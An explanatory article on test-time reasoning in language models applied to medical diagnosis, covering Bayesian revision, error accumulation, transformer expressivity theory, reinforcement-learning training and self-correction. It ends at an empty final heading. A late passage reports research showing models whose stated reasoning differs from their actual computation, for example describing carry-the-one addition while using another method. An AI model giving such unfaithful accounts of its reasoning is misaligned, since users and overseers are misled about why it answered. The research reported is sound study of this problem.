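# Test-time reasoning in large language models and multi-step medical diagnosis

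## What does diagnosis require of a language model?

Test-time reasoning is the practice of having a large language model, a program that generates text, work through a problem in writing before it answers. For several years, people usually asked a model a question and took its immediate answer. Models that first write out intermediate steps do substantially better on hard mathematics, coding and science problems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and they have become mainstream since January 2025. Medical diagnosis looks like a natural further use, because a physician making a diagnosis also moves through intermediate steps, and a mistake at one of them can make the diagnosis wrong.

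Studies of test-time reasoning in diagnosis make three kinds of comparison that are easy to confuse. Some compare a reasoning model with a different model, which may also differ in size, age and training data. Some compare the same model with more and less thinking, which comes closest to isolating the effect of the thinking. Others compare a model with physicians. This last kind can indicate how useful the model might be, but it doesn't show whether test-time reasoning helped, because a model can outperform physicians on a set of cases without its written reasoning having contributed anything.

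### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each run of its neural network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred forward passes.

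In single-pass answering, a model given a case history opens its reply with the name of a disease, so any weighing of the findings has to happen within the few passes that produce the name. With a chain of thought, the model first writes intermediate steps, for instance that the patient's pupils are small and that small pupils together with wheezing suggest a poison. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next. A user can ask for this in the prompt, but a reasoning model does it unprompted and at length because its developers trained it to.

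A model's reasoning trace is the text it generates before its answer. Users may see all of it, a summary or nothing, depending on the product. The model often also gives the reader an explanation of its answer, and the reasons in that explanation may not match the trace.

Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. A thinking budget caps it by limiting how many tokens a model may use for reasoning before it must answer. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes several ways of using more compute, two of which recur in medical studies. Sequential scaling lengthens or revises one line of reasoning. Parallel scaling samples several answers independently and selects among them, for example by vote. If seven of ten attempts at a case reach a diagnosis of pneumonia, the vote returns pneumonia, but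 voting doesn't help when most attempts go wrong in the same way.

### The steps of a diagnosis

The US National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, and repeat these steps until they judge that they know enough. To diagnose, a language model must perform five tasks within that cycle.

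When a 60-year-old woman becomes short of breath overnight, a week after a knee operation, the solver first has to pick out the findings that matter: the sudden onset, the recent surgery and a swollen calf that she mentions in passing, but probably not the hay fever in her notes. The solver then uses these to form a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. Here it might include a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism), pneumonia and heart failure. Next, the solver chooses a question or test, ideally one whose result will differ depending on which condition she has. The solver then has to use the result to adjust the probabilities in the right direction and by the right amount, and at some point stop investigating.

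The National Academies stress that clinicians can stop testing and start treatment before they are certain of a diagnosis, once they have reduced the doubt enough to choose well. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the harms and benefits of the treatment and on the burden of further testing on the patient, including delay. Pulmonary embolism can do serious harm if clinicians don't recognise it early, so the threshold for testing or treating it is low. The threshold is higher when needless treatment could do harm.

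Physicians sometimes diagnose by recognition. A clinician can recognize Lyme disease from a bull's-eye rash, but turns to slower analysis when the findings fit several diseases or none. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* traces the account of the deliberate method to studies of the 1970s, in which physicians and students thought aloud while they saw simulated patients. Both groups formed one or a few hypotheses early and then looked for information to confirm or refute them, but the experts' hypotheses were better. This is a reason to be cautious about a reasoning trace that has the form of a careful work-up, since the students' reasoning had that form too. The studies also found that doing well on one case did not predict doing well on another, so a handful of cases is too few to judge anyone's diagnostic ability.

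### One revision in numbers

Revising the probabilities is the only step with an exact standard, Bayes' theorem. The pretest probability is the probability of the disease before a test result arrives, and the posttest probability is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the result, is the probability of that result in a patient with the disease divided by its probability in a patient without it. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

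Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, set out the calculation for eye doctors. It goes by way of odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the clinician puts the chance of a clot at 20%. The pretest odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. A positive test with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which is a probability of 1.25 / 2.25, or about 56%. If a second test then comes back negative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2, the odds fall to 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 and the probability returns to 20%.

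Counting patients gives the same figures. Of 1,000 women like this one, 200 have a clot and 800 don't. If the first test is positive in 50% of the women with a clot and 10% of those without, its likelihood ratio is 50% / 10% = 5, and it gives 100 true positives and 80 false positives. So 100 of the 180 women who test positive, or 56%, have a clot. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines the likelihood ratio for a negative result as the share of diseased patients whom the test misses divided by the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears. A test that misses 18% of clots and clears 90% of healthy patients would have the ratio of 0.2 used in the example.

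So a positive result that is five times as common among the sick as among the healthy leaves the diagnosis only slightly more likely than not. Had the pretest probability been 2%, the same result would have raised it to about 9%. Physicians who overlook how rare a disease is make a well-known error called base-rate neglect. The order of the results does not affect the final probability. If the negative result comes first, the probability drops from 20% to about 5%, and the positive result then raises it back to 20%. A solver whose final estimate depends on the order has made an error.

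Several results can be combined in the same way. Parikh and colleagues follow a patient whose probability of glaucoma starts at 2.5%, the rate in the local population over forty. Raised eye pressure (likelihood ratio 6.25), a damaged optic disc (20) and an abnormal scan of the nerve fibres (20) together raise it above 98%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that one result does not help predict another among patients with the disease, or among those without it. A damaged disc and thinned nerve fibres partly reflect the same damage, so the true figure is probably lower. Clinicians seldom do this arithmetic. *Transforming clinical reasoning* notes that they usually revise by rule of thumb or from familiar schemas. The theorem is mainly useful for judging whether a revision was too large or too small.

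### Errors along the chain, and recovery from them

A multi-step diagnosis can go wrong at any step. If five steps are all necessary, each is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the diagnosis succeeds with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that if each step succeeds with probability p and the model corrects none of its errors, t steps in a row succeed with probability p^t. Small gains in per-step reliability therefore allow much longer chains. A chain becomes more likely to fail than to succeed at 14 steps if each step is 95% reliable, and at 69 steps if each is 99% reliable.

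Real models depart from the rule, in part by doing worse than it predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record held, the more often the models got a later turn wrong, although models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show this effect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, accordingly treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It describes runs that either go well or fail badly. The 77% is best read as an illustration of how quickly small risks add up, not as an estimate of how often a model misdiagnoses.

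Diagnosis also departs from the rule in a favorable way, because it seldom requires every step to be correct. Different findings can lead to the same diagnosis, so a physician who misses the swollen calf may still order the scan that shows the clot. A finding that does not fit can also lead the physician to revise a working diagnosis. In the worked example, if the woman has no clot, the first result misled the clinician and the second corrected the error. If a patient does not improve with treatment, that is another reason to reconsider the diagnosis, though a weak one, because people respond differently to the same drug.

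Recovering from a wrong hypothesis takes extra work. *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, a study in which trainee doctors thought aloud, found that some who tested a hypothesis too early had to repeat the whole cycle when it proved wrong. Others kept their first diagnosis until clear evidence, such as an X-ray, ruled it out. Recovery also requires another chance to gather information. A model that must name a disease from a fixed description, without asking further questions, can only reconsider the information it already has.

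### What different kinds of test can show

Researchers therefore learn different things from different test material. The most common kind is the multiple-choice exam. MedQA has questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, and the version in *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026) has 1,273 of them with five options each. MedXpertQA is harder, with 2,450 expert-level text questions and ten options each, which lowers the expected score from blind guessing from 20% to 10%. Questions like these are quick to score, and thousands of them give a stable average. But the question writer has already done much of the diagnostic work by choosing the findings and listing the differential as options, and the model doesn't have to order tests or decide when to stop.

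Clinicopathological conferences provide test cases without multiple-choice options. In these teaching exercises, which medical journals publish, an expert reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues, and a pathologist then reveals the diagnosis. A model given the case must produce its own differential diagnosis, and assessors can check whether the right disease is on the list and how high it ranks. The cases are unrepresentative because editors choose them to be instructive, and someone has already gathered and organized the findings. Older cases may also be in a model's training data.

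A model working from hospital records has to find the relevant facts in notes that were not written for an examination. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) builds such a test from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. It masks later information, which could give away the answer, so that the model has only what was available at the time of the decision. The recorded diagnosis may still be wrong, and the record includes only the tests that physicians thought to order. Even so, records are closer to practice than examinations are. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which a model's success on examination questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and the ranking of models could reverse between the two.

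Sequential diagnosis, in which a case unfolds in steps, comes closest to the full diagnostic cycle. The solver starts with little information and chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop, so the format tests both the choice of tests and the decision to stop. The organisers must find a way to supply results for tests that nobody ordered in the original case. The script concordance test is a narrower format that isolates the revision step. The solver receives a short case, a hypothesis and one new finding, and rates on a scale from −2 to +2 how the finding changes the hypothesis. The score reflects agreement with a panel of experts.

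### Recall, recognition and inference

Medical questions differ in how much reasoning they require, as two examination questions quoted in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) show. In the first, a patient has suspected rabies, and the candidate must already know which test to run on scrapings from the cornea. In the second, a mechanic became breathless while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is sweating, his pupils are small and he wheezes all over the chest. The candidate can infer the treatment from these details. Small pupils, sweating and wheezing point to overstimulated nerves, certain pesticides cause this, farm machinery may carry pesticide, and atropine blocks the effect. An emergency physician would more likely recognise the picture at once. A language model might do either, or it might recall the answer from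 a nearly identical question in its training data.

Thapa and colleagues tried to measure how often benchmark questions require more than recall. They trained a classifier on MedXpertQA, which labels 1,861 questions as reasoning and 589 as knowledge, and applied it to eleven medical and scientific question sets. It classified only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. The distinction is not sharp, since a medical expert matched the original labels only 79% of the time. The classifier matched them 81% of the time, and a crude rule based only on word count reached 72%. The exact percentage is therefore not very reliable, but the result casts doubt on the habit of treating a high score on these sets as evidence of reasoning.

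Classifying a question as reasoning-heavy does not show how a model answered it. The mechanic's case is classed that way, but a model could arrive at atropine by inference, recognition, recall or a lucky pick from the list. Even a faulty inference can lead to the right answer, for instance when two candidate diseases call for the same drug. This is why Jiang and colleagues insist that a correct final answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. A written chain of thought is not enough evidence either, because a model can write out plausible steps towards an answer that a familiar pattern had already fixed. Finding out whether the steps produced the answer takes an experiment, such as changing the size of the mechanic's pupils and seeing whether the answer changes.

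## How does step-by-step generation differ from answering in one pass?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a fixed stack of layers. The network keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. Each layer updates that vector in two steps: an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms the result. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

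Each layer can build only on the output of the layers below it. In one pass, a model with 80 layers can therefore perform about 80 sequential steps of computation, whether the patient has a sore throat or an unexplained fever. A longer case history gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but no additional sequential steps.

Writing a token gets around this limit. The program feeds the token back in at the bottom of the stack, so a result that emerged at layer 80 becomes available to layer 1 on the next pass. A 200-token chain of thought allows up to 200 × 80 = 16,000 sequential rounds. Real chains probably use far fewer, since many of their tokens only keep the sentences grammatical.

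The vectors computed for earlier tokens also stay available, but each layer can use only those from the layers below it. Layer 30 can use what layer 29 produced for an earlier token, but not what layer 80 produced. To pass information from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector behind it holds thousands of numbers.

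The generated text also works as a memory. A model that has written "probability of a clot now 56%" can use that figure when the next test result arrives instead of deriving it again. It is just as likely to reuse the figure if it is wrong.

### What the theory proves

Theorists have studied this difference by asking which problems a transformer could solve with perfectly chosen internal settings. A relevant example is a shell game in which a ball sits under one of five cups, someone repeatedly rearranges the cups, and the player must say where the ball ends up. The obvious method takes one small step per rearrangement. A faster method merges neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merges the results, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the game. Computer scientists conjecture that no fixed number of rounds is enough for games of every length.

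Problems that need only a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, make up a class called TC⁰. More exactly, they can be solved by circuits with a constant number of layers and a number of logic gates at most polynomial in the input's length, where some gates may output the majority of their inputs. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in this class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that how much a transformer gains by writing tokens first depends on how many it writes.

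| Tokens written before answering, for an input of n tokens | Rough number when n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Any problem that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the shell game |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

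Their general result places the power of a chain of thought between two standard measures of computation:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. The left side means that t(n) tokens are enough to solve any such problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t(n) steps. In the proof, each token records one change that the machine makes to its memory, and the transformer reconstructs the memory from these changes in later passes. The right side means that a Turing machine with about t(n) + log n memory cells can solve every problem the transformer can.

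Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion using circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Each token is the output of one gate, and on the next pass attention retrieves the two values that the next gate needs. They also proved a tighter limit for transformers without a chain of thought. If the hardware rounds every sum to a fixed number of digits, such a transformer cannot tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. The broad picture still holds in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a review that places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and those with one beyond it.

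The claim that a chain of thought adds power depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing the shell game. To prove what a chain makes possible, Merrill and Sabharwal also used an idealised form of attention and slightly altered two other components of the standard design, though their upper limits hold without those changes. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, which no developer would build.

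There is a larger gap between the theorems and trained models. Merrill and Sabharwal studied what a transformer can express, and they note that it may never learn to use the intermediate steps well. The limits on single-pass answering also apply only as inputs grow without bound. Merging the thousand rearrangements of that shell game in pairs takes ten rounds, so the theory does not rule out an 80-layer network solving it in one pass.

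Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four artificial tasks. Theorists believe three of these, including a version of the shell game, are inherently serial. Some networks learned to produce only the answer, while others learned to write out a chain of intermediate results that the researchers had designed. A control group received the same intermediate results as extra training signals but did not write them down before answering, which helps to separate the benefit of writing from the benefit of richer training data. On the shell game, networks that only answered mostly scored about 20%, the rate for guessing among five cups, while those with a chain of thought did well. Networks that used the chain beat the control group on all three serial tasks, by the widest margin when they had few layers. To save computing time, the researchers scored how reliably each network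 predicted the next token of a correct chain it was given, instead of having it write a whole chain alone. The result supports the theory for small networks and artificial tasks.

The theory gives a reason why writing out steps could help with diagnosis, but it leaves open how often a case needs more serial steps than one pass provides. Revising a probability after several independent test results isn't inherently serial, because a network can combine the likelihood ratios in parallel by adding their logarithms. A chain of inferences, where one conclusion suggests the next, is serial, but the examples in medical exams have perhaps three or four links. A chain of thought also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

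### From worked examples to reinforcement learning

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems in the prompt with the working written out, and the model then wrote out its own working on a new problem. On a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model solved about 57% this way, compared with about 18% when the examples showed only the answers. Both results came from the same model, so training and size can't explain the difference.

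Step-by-step generation seems to help for reasons beyond what the worked examples teach the model about solving such problems. Li and colleagues note that models also improve when the prompt contains no examples and only tells them to think step by step, and that they can improve even when the steps in the examples are wrong. The content of what the model writes also seems to matter. When Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots as long as a solution before answering, it did no better than when it answered at once. Li and colleagues' theory explains this result. The dots give the network more tokens to process in parallel, but because every dot is the same, they carry no intermediate result back to the network's first layer.

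A prompt can only draw on behavior the model has already learned, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The developer has the model attempt problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the network so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made the approach famous, but OpenAI published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The procedure relies on problems with answers that a program can check, such as a number in mathematics or code that must pass a set of tests.

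The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, works on one question at a time. Take the examination question about the mechanic with small pupils, where the right answer is atropine. Suppose the model writes eight separate chains of thought, of which two end in atropine. Each attempt receives a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

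advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The algorithm also caps the size of each update and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. It repeats this process many thousands of times on other questions.

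If six of the eight attempts had been right, the advantages would be 0.58 for a correct attempt and −1.73 for a wrong one. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the largest effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek first applied this training method to a model that had not been trained on example chains of thought. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, and its chains of thought grew longer although the training did not reward length. For the released model, DeepSeek added training on written examples, partly to make the chains readable.

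The reward depends only on the final answer and a format check, and every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. A chain that arrives at atropine because the model mistook the wheezing for asthma receives the same advantage, 1.73, as one that identifies the pesticide. Training therefore favours whatever text tends to precede correct answers. That text is often sound reasoning, but the procedure cannot directly distinguish sound steps from lucky ones.

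### Medical versions

Medicine has fewer answers that a simple program can check. A program that compares words would mark "heart attack" wrong if the answer key has "myocardial infarction". The developers of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, rewrote multiple-choice exam questions as open questions that still had a single correct answer. A second language model, the verifier, judges whether an answer matches the key. According to *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, the training used only 40,000 problems. The model first learned to imitate chains of thought written with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then underwent reinforcement learning with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization. This algorithm compares an attempt's score with the score that a separately trained network predicts for it, while DeepSeek's algorithm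 compares it with the average score of a group of attempts.

m1 was trained without reinforcement learning. It is an existing general model, Qwen2.5, trained to imitate chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a collection of medical questions. One version of m1 was trained on just 1,000 examples. Training a model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation, and DeepSeek used it to make smaller versions of R1.

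In both cases the model trains on exam questions, so it gets no practice in choosing a diagnostic test or deciding when to stop. It also learns any mistakes in the answer key or the verifier. A medical score for m1 reflects knowledge and habits from DeepSeek-R1 as well as the effect of thinking for longer.

### New abilities or easier access to old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test gives the original model many attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt success rate from 2% to 60%, the trained model is far more useful, but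 the original could already produce the solution.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the trained models did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each model had one attempt. With enough attempts, the original models matched them and often solved more of the problems. The training algorithm gives some reason to expect this, because a group with no correct attempt produces no update, so the model can only be rewarded for solutions it sometimes finds. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* describes s1, a general model trained on the written reasoning for only 1,000 selected questions, which beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics by up to 27%. A thousand examples seem too few to teach mathematics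 from the beginning, which also suggests that the training draws on abilities the model already has.

Liu and colleagues (2025) reported contrary evidence in *ProRL*. They continued reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and found problems that the trained model solved but the original failed on every attempt. A long series of updates could plausibly have this effect, since each one changes which solutions the model is likely to find next. The two results are compatible if short training mostly improves reliability, while long training on unfamiliar tasks can also enable the model to solve problems that the original could not.

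None of these experiments tested diagnosis, and multiple-choice medical questions would suit the method badly because someone guessing among five options has an 89% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten attempts. The dispute matters less for patients than for theory. A clinician who consults a model usually sees one answer, so it helps if that answer is right more often, whatever the source of the improvement.

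### What one pass can already do

Reinforcement learning may partly draw out what a model can already do, which raises the question of how much a model can infer before it writes anything. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, where they worked. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, and traced which features strengthened which others. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by suppressing groups of features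 in the original model.

In their simplest example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" straight away. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the unstated middle step of identifying the state. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, which suggests that inference and plain association both contributed to the answer.

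The medical case has the same structure. The patient in the prompt was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The word "preeclampsia" had not yet appeared in the prompt or the model's output.

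Features for preeclampsia were nevertheless active. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features, while the pain, headache and liver results contributed less. The model also had active features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can cause pain in the same part of the abdomen. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the symptom features weakened and the model's most likely question changed to whether the patient had lost her appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This medically sensible change is good evidence that the unstated diagnosis had helped produce the original question.

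Lindsey and colleagues state most of the limits of this evidence themselves. They chose a textbook presentation with one obvious diagnosis. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the network drew on the pregnancy and not on something else. The experiment also doesn't show that the network weighed the alternatives carefully. Pregnancy with high blood pressure is a familiar pattern that a physician would probably recognise too.

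Another of their cases strengthens this last doubt. A 45-year-old man had a month of increasing fatigue and breathlessness, and his ankles swelled by evening. The model proposed asking about chest pain, which is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of the heart's arteries. But the model's features for a blocked artery received only weak input from the symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis or had simply associated heart trouble with chest pain. They conclude that the model often follows logical steps but also uses many rules of thumb, some less clinically sound.

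Later work gives a better idea of how common unstated steps are. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that estimates which words the vectors at each layer make the model more likely to write later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the tool found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with an ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 factual questions that each required one unstated step. The replacement produced the answer that fitted the new step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

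The spider component might already contain the number 8, so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly, at different depths of the network. Exchanging the middle step took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have represented the animal before it worked out the number of legs. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model might have taken another route or the tool might have missed part of what the model was using. In its basic form, the tool covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which is a drawback in medicine because many disease names take several.

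A model can work through more than one unstated step in a single pass. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the tool's readings for the last token of the prompt, 21 first ranked first about 71% of the way up the network, 42 did so a little later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. The model computed these steps in order across successive layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, a calculation with enough steps would need more layers than the network has.

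Medical inference may reach that limit sooner than the number of layers suggests. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* reports that Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. If a diagnosis emerges only in the second half, the model may have already passed the layers that hold facts about that disease. Writing the diagnosis down sends it through those layers again. This would explain why naming an intermediate condition could help even with a short chain of inference, but it is a conjecture, and the map of where the model holds knowledge is coarse.

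Unstated steps seem to matter for some tasks and not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Anthropic adds in a summary of the research that a model that could not use any such components still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. Fluent medical prose is therefore poor evidence that a model has reasoned about the case.

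These experiments show that reasoning models are not the only ones that infer. A model that answers at once can also go through intermediate conclusions, at least when there are few of them and the material is familiar. A chain of thought gives it room for more and makes some of them visible to the reader. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses another way to add serial steps, in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly on its own internal vectors. Such a model could gain the extra computation without leaving a reasoning trace.

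A model also does computation that its written steps don't show. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that miscalculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. The paper also cites Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

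Barez and colleagues accept a simplified chain of thought as faithful, even if it omits some internal steps, as long as it includes the factors that mattered and relates them correctly. In the preeclampsia case, an account might pass that test without the features for nausea, but not without the pregnancy. The model may also have considered gallbladder disease even if the trace never mentions it.

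## When does checking its own work improve a model's answer?

Unless the model catches an error in its chain of thought, the error can spoil every step that builds on it. Researchers use the terms self-checking and self-correction for three different procedures. In backtracking, the model interrupts its reasoning trace, often with the word "Wait", and reconsiders an earlier step. In revision, a user or a program asks the model to look again after it has finished its answer. The third procedure, comparing samples, is the parallel scaling described earlier, and it usually selects an answer by vote.

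Backtracking and revision work only if the model can detect an error that it could not avoid making. This is possible when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku that takes an hour to solve but a minute to check, or when the model receives new information, such as a test result. Otherwise, the check relies on the same knowledge and tendencies that produced the error. For example, a model that has learned the wrong antidote for a poison will probably approve that antidote when it reviews its answer.

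### How much does "Wait" tell the reader?

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested backtracking by planting errors in partly written solutions and recording how the model continued. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "Wait" after 73.7% of the passages with an error, up from 47.1% before training. False alarms also increased, with the model writing "Wait" after 25.4% of the passages without an error, up from 19.9%.

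We can treat the word "Wait" like a diagnostic test for wrong steps. After training, the model writes it after 73.7% of wrong steps and 25.4% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, compared with 2.4 before training. If one step in ten is wrong, then in 1,000 steps the model would write "Wait" after 74 of the 100 wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones, so only 24% of its interruptions would follow an error. A false alarm matters little if the model rechecks the step and keeps it, but it does harm if the model abandons a correct step.

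Real revisions are harder to count than occurrences of a word. In a sample of 60 sentences, experts found that the share containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training. Labels from one of two language models that judged the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. Researchers often use language models for such labelling, so some published claims that training increases or decreases reflection may have the effect backwards.

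### The arithmetic of revision

Whether revising finished answers pays off depends on three numbers. Let a be the model's initial accuracy, r the share of its wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of its right answers that revision spoils. After revision, the right answers are those that were right and survived, a(1 − d), plus those that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − a)r:

accuracy after revision = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

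Suppose that when a model checks its work, it corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If it starts with 50 right answers out of 100, it keeps 47.5 of them and gains 15, so its accuracy rises to 62.5%. If it starts with 90, it keeps 85.5 and gains only 3, so its accuracy falls to 88.5%. The model checks equally well in both cases, but in the second it has nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct.

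Revision therefore helps only when (1 − a)r is greater than ad, or equivalently when

r / d > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side grows quickly with accuracy, from 3 for a model that starts at 75% to 19 for one that starts at 95% (Reitich, 2026, *Correction and Corruption*). At 95%, a model that changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones loses accuracy even if it fixes all its original errors. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters most for reasoning models, because they already answer most questions correctly.

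In the example, r / d is 6, so revision stops helping at an initial accuracy of 6/7, or about 86%. If the rates stayed the same, repeated revision would move accuracy towards that figure. A model that started at 50% would rise to 62.5% and then 70.6%, and one that started at 90% would fall to 88.5% and then 87.5%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit, r / (r + d), for repeated attempts at a question. Real models seem to stop improving sooner. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) ran up to five passes and found that almost all the gain came from the first revision.

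The two rates also depend on what information the model has when it revises. Reitich had two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading each other's worked solutions. Llama got 83.8% right at first. After reading Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Mistral got 34.6% right at first. It corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers, changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and rose to 85.2%. Outside information helps only if it is good enough, and a stronger model has more right answers to lose when that information is poor.

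### Recognising an error and repairing it

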